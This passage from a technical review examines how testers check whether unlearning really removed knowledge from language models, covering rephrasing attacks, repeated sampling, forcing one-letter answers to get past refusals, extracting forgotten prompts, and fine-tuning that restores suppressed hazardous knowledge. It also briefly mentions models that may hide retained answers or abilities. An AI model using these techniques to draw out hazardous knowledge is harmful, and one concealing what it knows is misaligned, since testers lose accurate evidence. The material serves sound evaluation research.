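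Rybak and colleagues did not test a model that had never learned the material, which would have shown how much of the 93% comes from this kind of steering. The low results for SimNPO and GradDiff are some evidence that the search can't steer every model to the right answer, but they could also mean that those two methods left the models less responsive to wording in general.

Open-ended questions avoid the problem of having only four answer options. On 400 TOFU questions, the search raised recovery from 2% to 60% for SimNPO and from 4.75% to 36.25% for NPO. SimNPO was more resistant than NPO on WMDP but less resistant on TOFU, so one test can't establish which method removes more knowledge.

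Open-ended prompts can give away the answer, however. Rybak and colleagues instructed the prompt-writing model not to include it, but in one of their published examples the hidden fact is that an author grew up in Karachi, and the rewritten question mentions Karachi. The unlearned model had already named the city in reply to the original question, but the automated judge missed it. The model had therefore leaked the fact, but its reply to the rewritten question was not evidence of this. Lynch and colleagues' rule of giving no credit for details in the prompt would have excluded that reply.

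### The Microsoft and UMass study

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, appeared in August 2026. Microsoft Research highlighted it on 30 November in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026). Gupta and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on the TOFU authors, used four methods to make it unlearn two of them, and asked the 40 questions about those two in eight styles, including role play, claims of authority and hypothetical framing. A second model refined the prompts, as in REBEL.

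The attacks succeeded in 87.5% of cases against the model with no unlearning, compared with 72.8% against NPO, 74.7% against SimNPO, 75.3% against AltPO (which also trains the model on plausible alternative answers) and 84.3% against RMU. Taken at face value, these rates mean that unlearning did little to stop someone who rephrased a question. Yet SimNPO had a forget quality of 0.999, almost the highest possible.

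Part of this contrast comes from the forget-quality measure. With only 40 questions, a statistical test can easily miss a real difference between two models, so a value near 1 is weak evidence of forgetting. Prompts in the "direct" style, which mostly just asked for a full factual answer, succeeded in 77.5% to 82.5% of cases. If these success rates are right, the models had forgotten little.

There are also problems with the success rates. An automated judge scored each response from 0 to 1 and counted anything above 0.2 as a leak. One of the researchers checked ten responses by hand and found that the judge had scored seven of them correctly. In one of the errors, the judge gave 0.739 to a response in which the model had invented occupations for an author's parents. The paper's main example of a leak is the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which is Kuwait City. A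 model with no training data about this author could guess that from the name.

Other leaks are much harder to dismiss. An NPO model reproduced, word for word, a long sentence about how the professions of another author's parents had influenced his writing, which it could not have done by guessing. The study therefore shows that some of the information survived, but not that 72.8% or 84.3% of it did. Running the same prompts on a model that had never been trained on data about the two authors would have given a better estimate of how much survived.

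Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages, without any attempt at persuasion, and counted leaks in only 2.95% of responses. This seems to conflict with Lizzo and Heck's results, but the measurements differ. Gupta and colleagues measured word overlap with a reference answer, and a correct answer in Arabic shares no words with an English reference unless someone translates one of them. They recorded no leaks in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. They caution that they had not checked their threshold against human judgement, so the low figure is weak evidence about whether translation can draw out leaks.

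### Asking the same question many times

Suppose the correct answer appears in a fraction r of a model's responses to one prompt, and the responses are independent. The probability of seeing it at least once in n samples is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If r is 1%, a tester who asks once will almost certainly miss the answer, but one who asks 200 times has an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of seeing it at least once.

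The formula also puts an upper limit on r when no sample is correct. If r were 1%, the chance of 300 misses in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. A tester who gets 300 misses in a row can therefore say with 95% confidence that r is below about 1%. For n misses in a row, the bound is about 3/n, so lowering it to one in 10,000 takes some 30,000 samples. The bound applies only to the prompt and settings tested. A different wording might produce the answer half the time, and 300 misses with the first wording would be no evidence against that.

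Scoring errors build up in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, then after 200 samples per question it will have flagged at least one response for 87% of the questions, even if the model has lost every fact. Sampling each question many times therefore requires a judge with a lower false-positive rate than asking it once.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how leakage grows with the number of samples. Their measure is the expected score of the most revealing of k responses. When each response is simply right or wrong, this is the probability that at least one of the k is right. They drew n = 200 responses to each question and, if c of them were correct, estimated that probability as

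1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain no correct response. With 2 correct responses in 200, for example, a random selection of 100 includes at least one of them about 75% of the time. Averaging over every selection gives a steadier estimate than drawing a single batch of k.

They applied this to TOFU with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the average share of questions with at least one correct response.

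| Model | 1 sample | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Taught the facts, no unlearning | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO, a variant | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| Unlearned with RULE, their own method | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| Never taught the facts | 16.9% | 62.2% |

The model in the last row had never learned anything about these authors, yet it gave a correct answer to 62% of the questions within 128 attempts, because many of the answers are guessable. The NPO model's 74.5% therefore greatly overstates how much knowledge survived. The evidence of surviving knowledge is the difference between the two models, which grew from 3.7 points with one sample to 12.3 points with 128, so repeated sampling did reveal more.

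RULE, which samples from the model during unlearning and also trains against the responses that leak the facts, has the opposite problem. Its model was right far less often than one that had never learned the facts. Reisizadeh and colleagues count this as success, and it is for someone who only wants the answers hidden. But under Deeb and Roger's definition, a score this far below guessing suggests that the model has retained the right answers and is avoiding them.

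News articles gave a similar result. One question asked for the new number of a Polish bus route that had been number 666. A model trained without the article produced the correct answer, 669, in at least one of 64 samples. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) tested the deletion of records from an assistant's memory. After 200 samples, deleted records leaked on 3 of 18 queries, the same rate as records the assistant had never stored. Without that comparison, the leaks of deleted records would have looked like a failed deletion.

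Multiple-choice questions are especially unsuitable for repeated sampling because a model that picks one of four letters at random has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore also asked WMDP biosecurity questions without options and had another model grade the answers. After unlearning with RMU, Zephyr-7B leaked more as they took more samples. After unlearning with NPO, it produced gibberish and leaked nothing, but this was a sign of damage, since it chose "I don't know" more than 90% of the time when they added that as a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions.

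The sampling settings strongly affected the results. Temperature controls how evenly choices are spread over likely and unlikely tokens. Top-p limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together reach a set share of the probability, such as 20% when top-p is 0.2. On TOFU, leakage barely grew with more samples when top-p was 0.2, even at a high temperature, but it grew even at a low temperature when top-p was 1, which excludes no tokens. Often the only real obstacle was the first token of an answer, and once that was sampled, the model completed the answer with high confidence. If an API fixes top-p at a low value, a tester could therefore take thousands of samples and never see an answer that the model would readily complete after the first token.

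Token probabilities can make much of this sampling unnecessary. In the study of private information described earlier, Hu and colleagues unlearned postcodes from a model until its ordinary answers were nonsense and it appeared to have forgotten every one, yet they recovered 97% of the postcodes from the token scores. Postcodes also make better test questions than the birthplace of someone called Al-Kuwaiti, because they are much harder to guess.

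### Applying these tests to deployed closed models

Most of the unlearned models in these experiments are open-weight models with between one and eight billion parameters. The researchers knew exactly which facts they had tried to remove, and sometimes had a reference model that had never learned them. Doshi and Stickland wrote in 2024 that they knew of no deployed system that used LLMU or RMU. The success rates therefore can't be carried over to a commercial model, although anyone with API access can use most of the same kinds of prompt.

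Researchers have sampled deployed models for purposes other than testing a developer's claim to have removed something. Maharjan and Liu tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for ordinary recall. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) cites work by Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) on extracting books from production language models, which shows that sampling can expose what a commercial model has memorised.

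A tester of a closed model may not know which facts the developer tried to remove. Sampling can help identify them when unlearning has left recognisable refusals. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) used only text access and examples of the retained data to work out what three methods that leave such refusals had targeted. They identified the forgotten person or subject every time and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions. This can help a tester decide what to probe, but it can also lead an attacker to the most sensitive subjects.

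These experiments mostly tested post-hoc unlearning, while closed-model developers usually describe data filtering. A filtered model has no trained-in refusal or scrambling for a prompt to get around, but if the filter missed a few documents, rewording and repetition might still bring out a weakly learned fact. The closest comparison in these experiments is the TOFU model that never learned the facts, which is what a perfect filter would produce. It still answered 62% of the questions correctly after 128 samples. An outsider who got that result from a closed model would normally have no such reference model, and could easily mistake the result for proof that the filter had failed.

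## When does an answer, or a failure to answer, mislead the tester?

A correct answer is evidence of retained knowledge only if the model could not easily have got it another way. Models can guess, pick up clues from multiple-choice options, work the answer out from general science, or take it from the prompt or a search engine. A missing answer doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because refusal training or a filter can hold back a fact that is still in the weights. Testers can control for many of these possibilities through an API, but they usually lack the best control, an equally capable model that never learned the material.

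### Clues in the answer options

*Deep Ignorance* gave three open models the four answer options for each of WMDP's 1,273 biosecurity questions, but not the question itself. The models scored between 50% and 55%, about twice the score expected from guessing. All three got the same 405 questions right, whereas independent guessing would have produced about 20. Memorised test answers are an unlikely explanation, because the highest-scoring model has a reported knowledge cutoff three months before WMDP came out.

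Some test questions contain crude clues to the right answer. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) looked at 28 WMDP cybersecurity questions. The right answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions where an attack had raised a model's accuracy, and in 14% of the other seven. A question's wording can also give away the answer. One question asks what a program's maximum-length setting does, and the right answer is that it sets the maximum length.

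But choosing correctly without the question can also take knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a list containing a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question was about recycling. Models may be using knowledge in a similar way on many of the 405 questions. In *Deep Ignorance*, a model trained on unfiltered text got 73.3% of them right and one trained on heavily filtered text got 49.1%, a gap of 24 points. On the other 868 questions the gap was less than nine points. If models could find the 405 answers from clues alone, filtering should have made little difference to their scores on those questions.

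The two filtered models still scored 39.9% and 41.2% on the whole biosecurity test. A closed model that scores 40% might therefore have been filtered just as effectively, even though guessing gives only 25%.

One control is to remove the answer options. *Deep Ignorance* did this for the questions that make sense without them, and compared the probabilities a model gave to the text of each answer. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.4% on the full test and 46.3% without the options, though some of the drop may come from the harder format. A tester without access to token probabilities can ask an open question and grade the reply.

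Options are a bigger problem with models that reason before they answer. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 general benchmarks, with and without options. Suppose a model gets a fraction F of the open questions right. If it knew only those answers and guessed the rest from k options, it would score

F + (1 − F)/k.

With F at 40% and four options, the expected score with random guessing on the rest is 55%. If the model scores 70%, the other 15 points came from using the options. Raman and colleagues found that large models did significantly better on multiple choice than in free text when they could reason after seeing the options. Multiple choice remained a good guide to free-text ability when the models reasoned only before seeing the options. Replacing the right answer in some questions with a statement that no other option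 was correct also helped. Making the wrong options harder did not reliably help.

### Answers by deduction

A model can still work out the answer to an open question from other facts it retains. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that has unlearned the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model retains the facts that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, anyone who extracts both can deduce the unlearned fact. The paper calls unlearning "deep" only if the retained facts no longer imply the target under a given set of logical rules.

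They tested this with 100 invented people, 400 family relationships and 48 rules. When they used four common unlearning methods to remove a single relationship, the methods either left enough facts to deduce it or destroyed more than 20% of the unrelated facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in newer models with 27 and 31 billion weights. After unlearning only the target facts about Harry Potter characters, the models could still supply other facts from which the target facts could be inferred.

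*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that, for five unlearning methods and most of the models tested, multi-step questions recovered more of the unlearned facts than direct questions. It attributed this to unlearning having left relationships between facts intact. A correct answer to a multi-step question therefore doesn't show a tester whether the model kept the fact itself or kept only related facts and inferred it from them.

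If a model deduces an answer from knowledge it is permitted to have, the answer refutes a claim that the model cannot provide the information, but not a claim that the knowledge is absent from the model if that claim covers only facts that nobody could infer from permitted knowledge.

The better a model reasons, the more answers it can deduce without having learned them, just as a good chemist can often predict how two ordinary compounds will react without having read about the reaction. A correct answer about a mechanism or consequence may therefore be deduced rather than remembered. Reasoning alone can't produce arbitrary details, such as the year the World Health Organization was founded or the code number a laboratory gave a sample. A tester who wants to catch a failed removal should ask mostly about such details, because deduction is a weak explanation for getting them right.

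If the provider shows the model's written reasoning, it can help testers distinguish recall from deduction. A model that states the fact at once is more likely to be recalling it than one that reaches it over several steps, although a model can also combine two facts without writing anything down. *REDaCT* (2026) holds that unlearning must cover the reasoning as well as the final answer, because a model can reconstruct the forgotten information in its reasoning even if the answer leaves it out. None of these studies measured how often a leading closed model can work out hazardous facts that it never learned, so they don't show what share of correct answers deduction could explain.

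### Answers from the prompt or a search engine

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's knowledge broadly, as information in its weights, in the prompt or available for retrieval. Only the first bears on a claim about removal from the weights. A tester can fairly easily exclude retrieval by using the API with web search and other tools switched off. Chat apps are less suitable, because they may search without being asked or draw on the tester's earlier conversations.

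The prompt is harder to rule out as the source of an answer. Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why with a toy example in which a model must not reason about tigers. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and anything big and striped that gallops is a zebra. Even if the developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, it has to leave "big" and "striped", because the model needs them for zebras. A user can then define a tiger in the prompt using those words, and the model can reason about tigers again. The researchers call this "ununlearning".

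This is an argument rather than an experiment, but it assumes only that the developer wants to keep the general knowledge and that the model can apply a definition it has just read. Both are true of any useful chat model. The argument applies even to a model that never saw the forbidden material, and no unlearning method could do better than that. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will need to filter requests and answers even if unlearning works perfectly.

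If the tester explains the subject in the prompt, the model's answer is not evidence about what its weights contain. This also applies to filtered models, which can still use hazardous information from a prompt. Experts are especially likely to supply the answer by accident, because a precise technical question can contain most of it. They can avoid this by shortening the question until it reveals none of the answer.

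### Facts that the model was supposed to keep

A tester can also mistake permitted knowledge for a failed removal when the same fact appears in both the forget set and the retain set of an unlearning experiment. *From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces LUCID, a tool for finding these overlaps. LUCID turns each set of texts into a list of simple facts, such as "Harry Potter attends Hogwarts School." It then drops every forget-set fact that is also on the retain-set list, and a language model writes questions about the rest.

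Applying LUCID to MUSE, an unlearning benchmark with news and book sections, showed that about a third of the facts in each forget set were also in the retain set. The overlap was even greater in the questions that came with MUSE. Under a loose matching rule, the book questions covered 2,922 facts, but only 473 remained after LUCID removed the overlaps. Most of that test therefore measured knowledge the model should have kept.

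On the news articles, removing overlaps cut the number of answers flagged as remembered by 71% to 73% under a strict word-matching rule, and by 58% to 59% when a second model compared meanings. These figures exaggerate the effect, because the test also shrank from 126,224 questions to 69,609. For one unlearning method, the share of questions flagged fell from 14% to 7% under word matching and from 46% to 34% under the comparison of meanings, so leaving the overlaps in would still cause a large error in an audit.

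In a manual check, only 76% of the facts LUCID extracted from news and 61% of those from books were accurate. LUCID also needs both sets, which outsiders don't have for a closed model. The best substitute is probably to choose facts found only in specialised hazardous sources and check that ordinary textbooks don't contain them.

### Look-alike questions and reference models

*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) recommends contrast sets, which are pairs of questions that look alike but have different answers. For example, a tester can ask when the World Health Organization was founded, with the options 1945, 1946, 1948 and 1949, and then ask the same question about the United Nations, which was founded in 1945. A model that picks 1948 both times is not basing its answer on the question.

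The tester can ask open questions about invented subjects. If a model confidently gives a founding year for an organisation that never existed, its confidence about real ones is weak evidence that it knows the answer. The tester can also assign each invented organisation a plausible year at random and count how often the model's answer matches it. This estimates how often guessing succeeds on such questions and how often the grader accepts a wrong answer.

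A reference model controls for guessing, deduction and hints in the prompt as long as it is as capable as the model under test, but that condition is hard to meet. The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models have about seven billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, which is very little by current standards. A frontier model that also lacked the hazardous knowledge would probably guess and deduce better than they do. A tester who used them as the reference for such a model would therefore tend to conclude that removal had failed when it had not.

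### Refusal, filtering and ignorance

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* that a refusal is not a sign of ignorance. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, two ordinary chat models with no unlearning, all the WMDP questions in two forms. In the open form, Llama refused in about 10% of its responses and Qwen in about 1%. When the prompt included the answer options and an instruction to reply with one letter, the models almost never refused. They correctly answered the questions they had refused in the open form about as often as those they had never refused.

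The instruction mattered more than the options. On 154 questions that Llama mostly refused in the open form but answered correctly with options, adding the instruction lowered the probability that it would begin a refusal from about 50% to about 5%. If a closed model behaves the same way, a tester can compare the two forms to find out whether a refusal was hiding an answer. However, the options may again give clues to the answer, and a larger model with stronger safeguards may refuse in both forms.

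A filter outside the model blocks an answer whether or not the model retains the relevant knowledge. The tester should record a blocked answer as missing, because counting it as wrong would understate the model's knowledge. The table lists some signs that help distinguish the possible causes of a failure to answer.

| Cause | Helpful sign | Why the sign can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model refuses an open question but answers it in another format | The other format may give the answer away |
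| Filter outside the model | The service returns an error code or a fixed message, or cuts the answer off partway | The service may word its message like one of the model's own refusals |
| Training to reply "I don't know" | The model claims ignorance of one subject but answers equally obscure questions about similar ones | Real gaps in training data can be just as narrow |
| Real ignorance | The model attempts an answer, and its accuracy stays at the guessing rate in every format | A thorough method of suppression could produce the same result |

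It can be particularly hard to recognise when a model has been trained to reply "I don't know". One unlearning method, LUNAR, steers the model's activations on questions about forgotten material towards those it has when it really doesn't know the answer. Au and colleagues found that a Gemma model unlearned this way refused questions about a forgotten person the same way it refused questions about people and details it had never learned. The problem is more serious with models built to hide their abilities.

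A model may also score poorly because the test format is unfamiliar. *Deep Ignorance* checked for this by fine-tuning a filtered and an unfiltered model on 98,764 multiple-choice examples from MMLU, after removing any that matched its blocklist. Both gained only about two points on the 868 harder biosecurity questions, so the filtered model remained well behind. This suggests that it lacked knowledge of the subject, not just familiarity with the format. An outsider could run a similar check if the provider sold hosted fine-tuning.

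### Marks of unlearning in ordinary answers

Some unlearning methods change how a model writes, even about subjects unrelated to the knowledge they target. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained a small classifier to tell whether a response came from a model's original or unlearned version. They report over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing, even on prompts unrelated to the forget set.

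That figure depends heavily on activations, which API users don't see. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Papernotes' summary of the experiments, reports that with text alone, the classifier's accuracy on responses to MMLU questions after RMU unlearning was 54% for Zephyr-7B, 79% for Llama-3.1-8B and 96% for Yi-34B. NPO does more general damage, and the classifier recognised it in Zephyr's text 99% to 100% of the time. Because RMU altered Zephyr but left little trace in its text, failing to find traces is weak evidence that a developer didn't alter a model.

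The classifier also needs training examples from before and after the unlearning, but developers of closed models seldom offer an otherwise identical earlier version. If the developer changed several things between two releases, the classifier might be detecting any of them. A classifier trained on other models might avoid the problem. Chen and colleagues report that detection transfers well from one model to another, but they used activations, and Papernotes notes that classifiers trained on Llama transferred poorly.

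Au and colleagues' search for forgotten questions, published in September 2026, starts from questions the developer did not try to remove. It does not require the earlier model.

1. The program takes names from these questions and turns the rest into templates, such as "Where was this person born?"
2. It puts different names into different templates, sends the questions to the model and scores how much each response resembles a refusal.
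3. It keeps a running estimate of how suspicious each name is and how informative each template is, and spends most of its remaining queries on the most promising combinations.
4. It retests the leading names on a shared set of templates, because unlearning often makes a model refuse questions about related people too.
5. It puts the names it has settled on into every template and keeps the questions that the model refuses most strongly.

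On TOFU, where trying every combination would take 804,138 queries, the search used at most 5,000. Across the three datasets, only 58% to 68% of the questions it reconstructed were in the forget set. The method also assumes that the forgotten names appear in the retained questions, which may not be true when a developer has tried to remove a hazardous subject entirely.

In *FUMA*, Mou, Deepak and colleagues got a much weaker result from text. They made each copy of Llama-2 7B unlearn one question-answer pair, then showed GPT-4 a copy's answers to five questions and asked it to pick the unlearned one. GPT-4 was right 22.5% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. With access to the weights, they could identify the unlearned question 99% of the time. The methods that Au and colleagues tested leave refusals that a search can find, while these models gave plausible wrong answers. Text is therefore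 likely to expose unlearning mainly when the method leaves a recognisable kind of response.

Such marks show that someone altered the model. They can support a developer's claim of unlearning, and they would be surprising in a model whose developer claimed only to have filtered the training data. They don't show whether the knowledge is gone. In one of Au and colleagues' tests, a model unlearned with NPO gave none of the forgotten answers, yet the search reconstructed 96% of the forgotten questions. The refusals would have looked the same whether the answers were absent from the weights or merely suppressed.

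Some attacks recover the forgotten text by using the model as it was before unlearning. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) tests such an attack on exact unlearning, in which the developer retrains the model from scratch without the chosen data. The attack compares the two models' token scores to work out what the developer removed. On TOFU, the extraction success rate was 7% with the old model alone, 0.5% with the new one alone and 12% with both. The old model still contains the data, so the attack can succeed even when the new model retains none of it. A tester who uses an earlier version to find promising questions therefore has to get the answers from the new version alone.

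## How can retraining on some facts reveal whether others are still there?

When a model fails to answer questions about a set of facts, fine-tuning it on some of them and testing it on the others can help show whether the untrained facts are still in the weights. The test facts have to be kept out of the training examples because any working model can learn facts that appear there. Deeb and Roger used this method and recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every unlearning method in their main experiments. High recovery is strong evidence that removal failed, but low recovery is harder to interpret, partly because unlearning sometimes just breaks the model.

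### The method

The test, which Deeb and Roger call "retraining on T" after the training set T, has five steps.

1. The tester collects facts that the model should have lost, choosing ones that give no clue to one another.
2. The tester splits them at random into a training set and a held-out set.
3. The tester asks the model about the held-out facts and records its accuracy.
4. The tester fine-tunes the model on the training set only.
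5. The tester asks about the held-out facts again.

One of their datasets consists of twentieth-century events and the years they happened, including the release of the arcade game Pac-Man in 1980 and Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain in 1975. Suppose a model stops giving either date after unlearning. The tester trains it on the Pac-Man date and several hundred others, then asks about Juan Carlos. If it now answers 1975, it can't have learned that from the retraining data, which only gave dates for other events.

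The date might return because the developer applied the same unlearning procedure to both sets of facts. If the procedure mainly made the model less likely to answer such questions correctly, training it to answer some of them may undo that effect for the rest.

### Why the training cannot have supplied the answers

The formal definition of removal allows a tester to do anything with the weights, as long as the procedure does not itself supply the answer. Splitting the facts is a way to meet that condition. Let A be the answers to the held-out questions, T the training facts and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The total information about A that the tester has is

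I(U(θ), T; A) = I(T; A) + I(U(θ); A | T).

The first term on the right is the information the training facts give about the held-out answers, which is zero if the facts are independent. The second is the information the weights add beyond the training facts, which is zero if unlearning fully removed both sets. If both terms are zero, no kind of fine-tuning could make the model do better than chance on the held-out questions. If the facts are independent and the model still beats chance by more than luck can explain, the weights must still have contained information about the answers.

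Making the questions independent takes work because WMDP contains near-duplicates and groups of questions that test the same skill with different numbers. A model trained on one of these could answer another without having retained anything. Deeb and Roger used keywords and an automated measure of similarity to remove such questions, which left 785 of the 3,260 biosecurity and cybersecurity questions. Most of the questions they removed were probably fine, but they preferred a strict filter.

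Clues in the answer options can also spoil the test. For example, several hundred training questions could teach the model to pick the longest option, which would raise its held-out score even if it had no hidden knowledge. Removing duplicates doesn't prevent this, so the tester needs either facts with randomly generated answers or a reference model that gets the same training.

### What Deeb and Roger found

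Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, an open model, and four datasets.

| Dataset | Facts | Main advantage or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major twentieth-century events | The model already knew many of them from pretraining |
| MMLU | Questions from groups of subjects with little in common | Training and held-out questions come from different subjects |
| Deduplicated WMDP | Biosecurity and cybersecurity questions | Closest to the real use of unlearning |
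| Random birthdays | Invented people with random birth years | Independent by design, but the model had to learn them first |

In each run, they trained on 628 facts and held out 157. They repeated the test with a different held-out set and averaged the results.

They tested RMU, gradient difference (gradient ascent plus ordinary training on the retain set), and a method that trains the model on false statements made from the wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They set each method's strength so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on the knowledge it was meant to keep. They used plain sentences for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, because unlearning should remove a fact in every format.

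RMU and gradient difference lowered accuracy on the forget set considerably, and training on false statements lowered it less. Retraining then brought accuracy on the held-out facts close to its original level in every case. On the dates, it recovered much of the supposedly lost knowledge even when RMU was made strong enough to push accuracy on the retained knowledge down to 25%. Li and colleagues had published a Zephyr-7B model unlearned with RMU that looked like a success on WMDP, but retraining restored most of its lost accuracy too.

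Two further experiments make these results more convincing. In the first, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen the random birthdays, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. It scored 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%, but this was the best result from six learning rates, each scored after every one of six passes through the data. Choosing the best of many scores tends to produce a number somewhat above chance even if the model knows nothing, and they put the sampling error alone at up to 5.5 points. The 31.2% is therefore little evidence that training on some birthdays helped the model infer the others. The same selection will have slightly raised the unlearned models' scores. A tester can avoid this by using a third group of facts to choose the settings.

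The second experiment checked that the test can find knowledge known to be present. Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays while training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% of them right. Then they froze those layers and applied gradient difference to the second half. The weights that stored the birthdays could not change, so any loss of accuracy had to be suppression. They also trained the model to keep other birthdays, so that it couldn't succeed by getting every birthday question wrong. Accuracy was 72% on the birthdays it was meant to keep and fell to 32% on those it was meant to lose. Retraining raised the latter to 92%.

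### Facts hidden separately, and skills

The test could still miss suppressed knowledge, because it depends on unlearning having affected the training facts and the held-out facts in a similar way. Deeb and Roger expect that if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, such as a different layer, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others. The birthday experiment only partly addresses this concern. It forced the model to treat individual birthdays differently, but all the hiding happened in one training run and in the same half of the network. Deeb and Roger say it is unclear how well the result carries over to knowledge hidden in less artificial ways.

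The test doesn't cover skills, and neither does the formal definition, because skills don't divide into independent facts. If a tester trains a model on half of a set of programming exercises and it improves on the other half, the model may have recovered a suppressed ability to program or just learned some programming.

### The recovery rate and its correction for guessing

Deeb and Roger summarise each result as a recovery rate:

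recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the question format can raise any model's score. Suppose an unlearned model scores 30% on the held-out questions before retraining and 62% afterwards, while the original scores 68% after the same training. The recovery rate is 62 ÷ 68, or 91%.

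This number overstates how well the test works, because a model can get a quarter of four-choice questions right by guessing. Subtracting 25 points from both scores gives (62 − 25) ÷ (68 − 25) = 37 ÷ 43, or 86%. The correction is much larger for a model that knows nothing.

| Held-out accuracy after retraining | Uncorrected recovery rate | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 91% | 86% |
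| 25% (pure guessing) | 37% | 0% |

Complete removal would therefore look like a 37% recovery on the uncorrected measure. Deeb and Roger report an uncorrected recovery of 88%. If their original model had scored 68%, the corrected figure would be 81%, which is still a clear failure to remove the knowledge.

If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know, it probably knows about 49% of the answers when it scores 62%, and about 57% when it scores 68%. The corrected recovery rate is 49% divided by 57%.

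### What an outsider can calculate

Without the original model's score, an outsider can't calculate a recovery rate, but can still measure how far the retrained model scores above chance and above a reference model.

Both comparisons need error bars. For an accuracy p on n questions, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 157 held-out questions, a score of 62% has a margin of 7.6 points, giving a range of about 54% to 70%, which is too high to be explained by guessing. If a reference model that never learned the material scores 31% after the same training, the difference is 31 points with a margin of about 10.5. Even the low end of that margin would be strong evidence of retained knowledge.

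The reference model matters most when the questions contain clues, as WMDP's do, because a model can then score above the 25% baseline without knowing the answers. If no equally capable reference model is available, the outsider can ask for arbitrary details without giving answer options, which leaves fewer clues for a more capable model to exploit after retraining.

With little extra work, testers can also include questions about invented people or organisations, with answers chosen at random, in both the training set and the held-out set. The model should learn the invented facts in the training set and score at chance on the held-out ones. If it beats chance on the held-out invented facts, the training has taught it some pattern in the questions, and its recovery on the real facts is suspect.

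A sample of 157 questions is enough to detect a large recovery but could easily miss a small one. A model that still knows one answer in ten and guesses the rest would score 32.5% on average. The margin of error around the 25% expected from guessing alone is 6.8 points, so a tester would have little better than an even chance of noticing the difference. With 1,000 questions, the margin would shrink to 2.7 points and the tester would almost certainly notice. But 1,000 independent facts about a hazardous subject may be hard to find, because strict filtering left fewer than 800 of WMDP's biosecurity and cybersecurity questions combined.

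### Retraining on related or unrelated text

A tester may not know enough of the missing facts to split them into training and test sets. Hu and colleagues, in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, showed that fine-tuning on loosely related material can also bring knowledge back. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to make a small model, Phi-1.5, unlearn ten of the fictional authors in the TOFU dataset. They picked one book by each author and left every question that mentioned it out of the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on some of the remaining questions, the model could again produce the missing titles.

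They did the same with the Harry Potter books and Llama-2-7B. They left every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" out of the fine-tuning text. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily" before fine-tuning and "Hermione Granger" afterward.

In both experiments, the missing words came back more than 70% of the time after light unlearning but were harder to recover after heavier unlearning. More fine-tuning didn't always help. On TOFU, the success rate fell after about 40 steps, so a tester who checks the model only at the end of a long run could miss an earlier recovery.

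Hu and colleagues tested models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge by fine-tuning them on general information from public articles about the subject. They made sure this information contained no direct answers to the test questions, and they report that the models again produced harmful knowledge. The test is realistic because anyone can find public articles, but it is less conclusive than a test on independent facts. An article that doesn't state an answer may still help a capable model work it out. They also used another model to score open answers, and an unlearned model that had been producing nonsense could score better just by writing sensibly about the subject. A recovered name or book title is stronger evidence because general knowledge of the subject wouldn't supply it.

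Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that fine-tuning on just ten unrelated examples could restore most of the hazardous capability that RMU had suppressed. Because the examples have nothing to do with the hazardous subject, the tester doesn't need to worry that they gave away the answers. The result also suggests that RMU's effect is quite shallow. If unrelated examples fail to restore anything, though, that is probably weaker evidence of removal than a failure with examples from the forget set, which target the suppression more directly.

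### Broken models can look resistant

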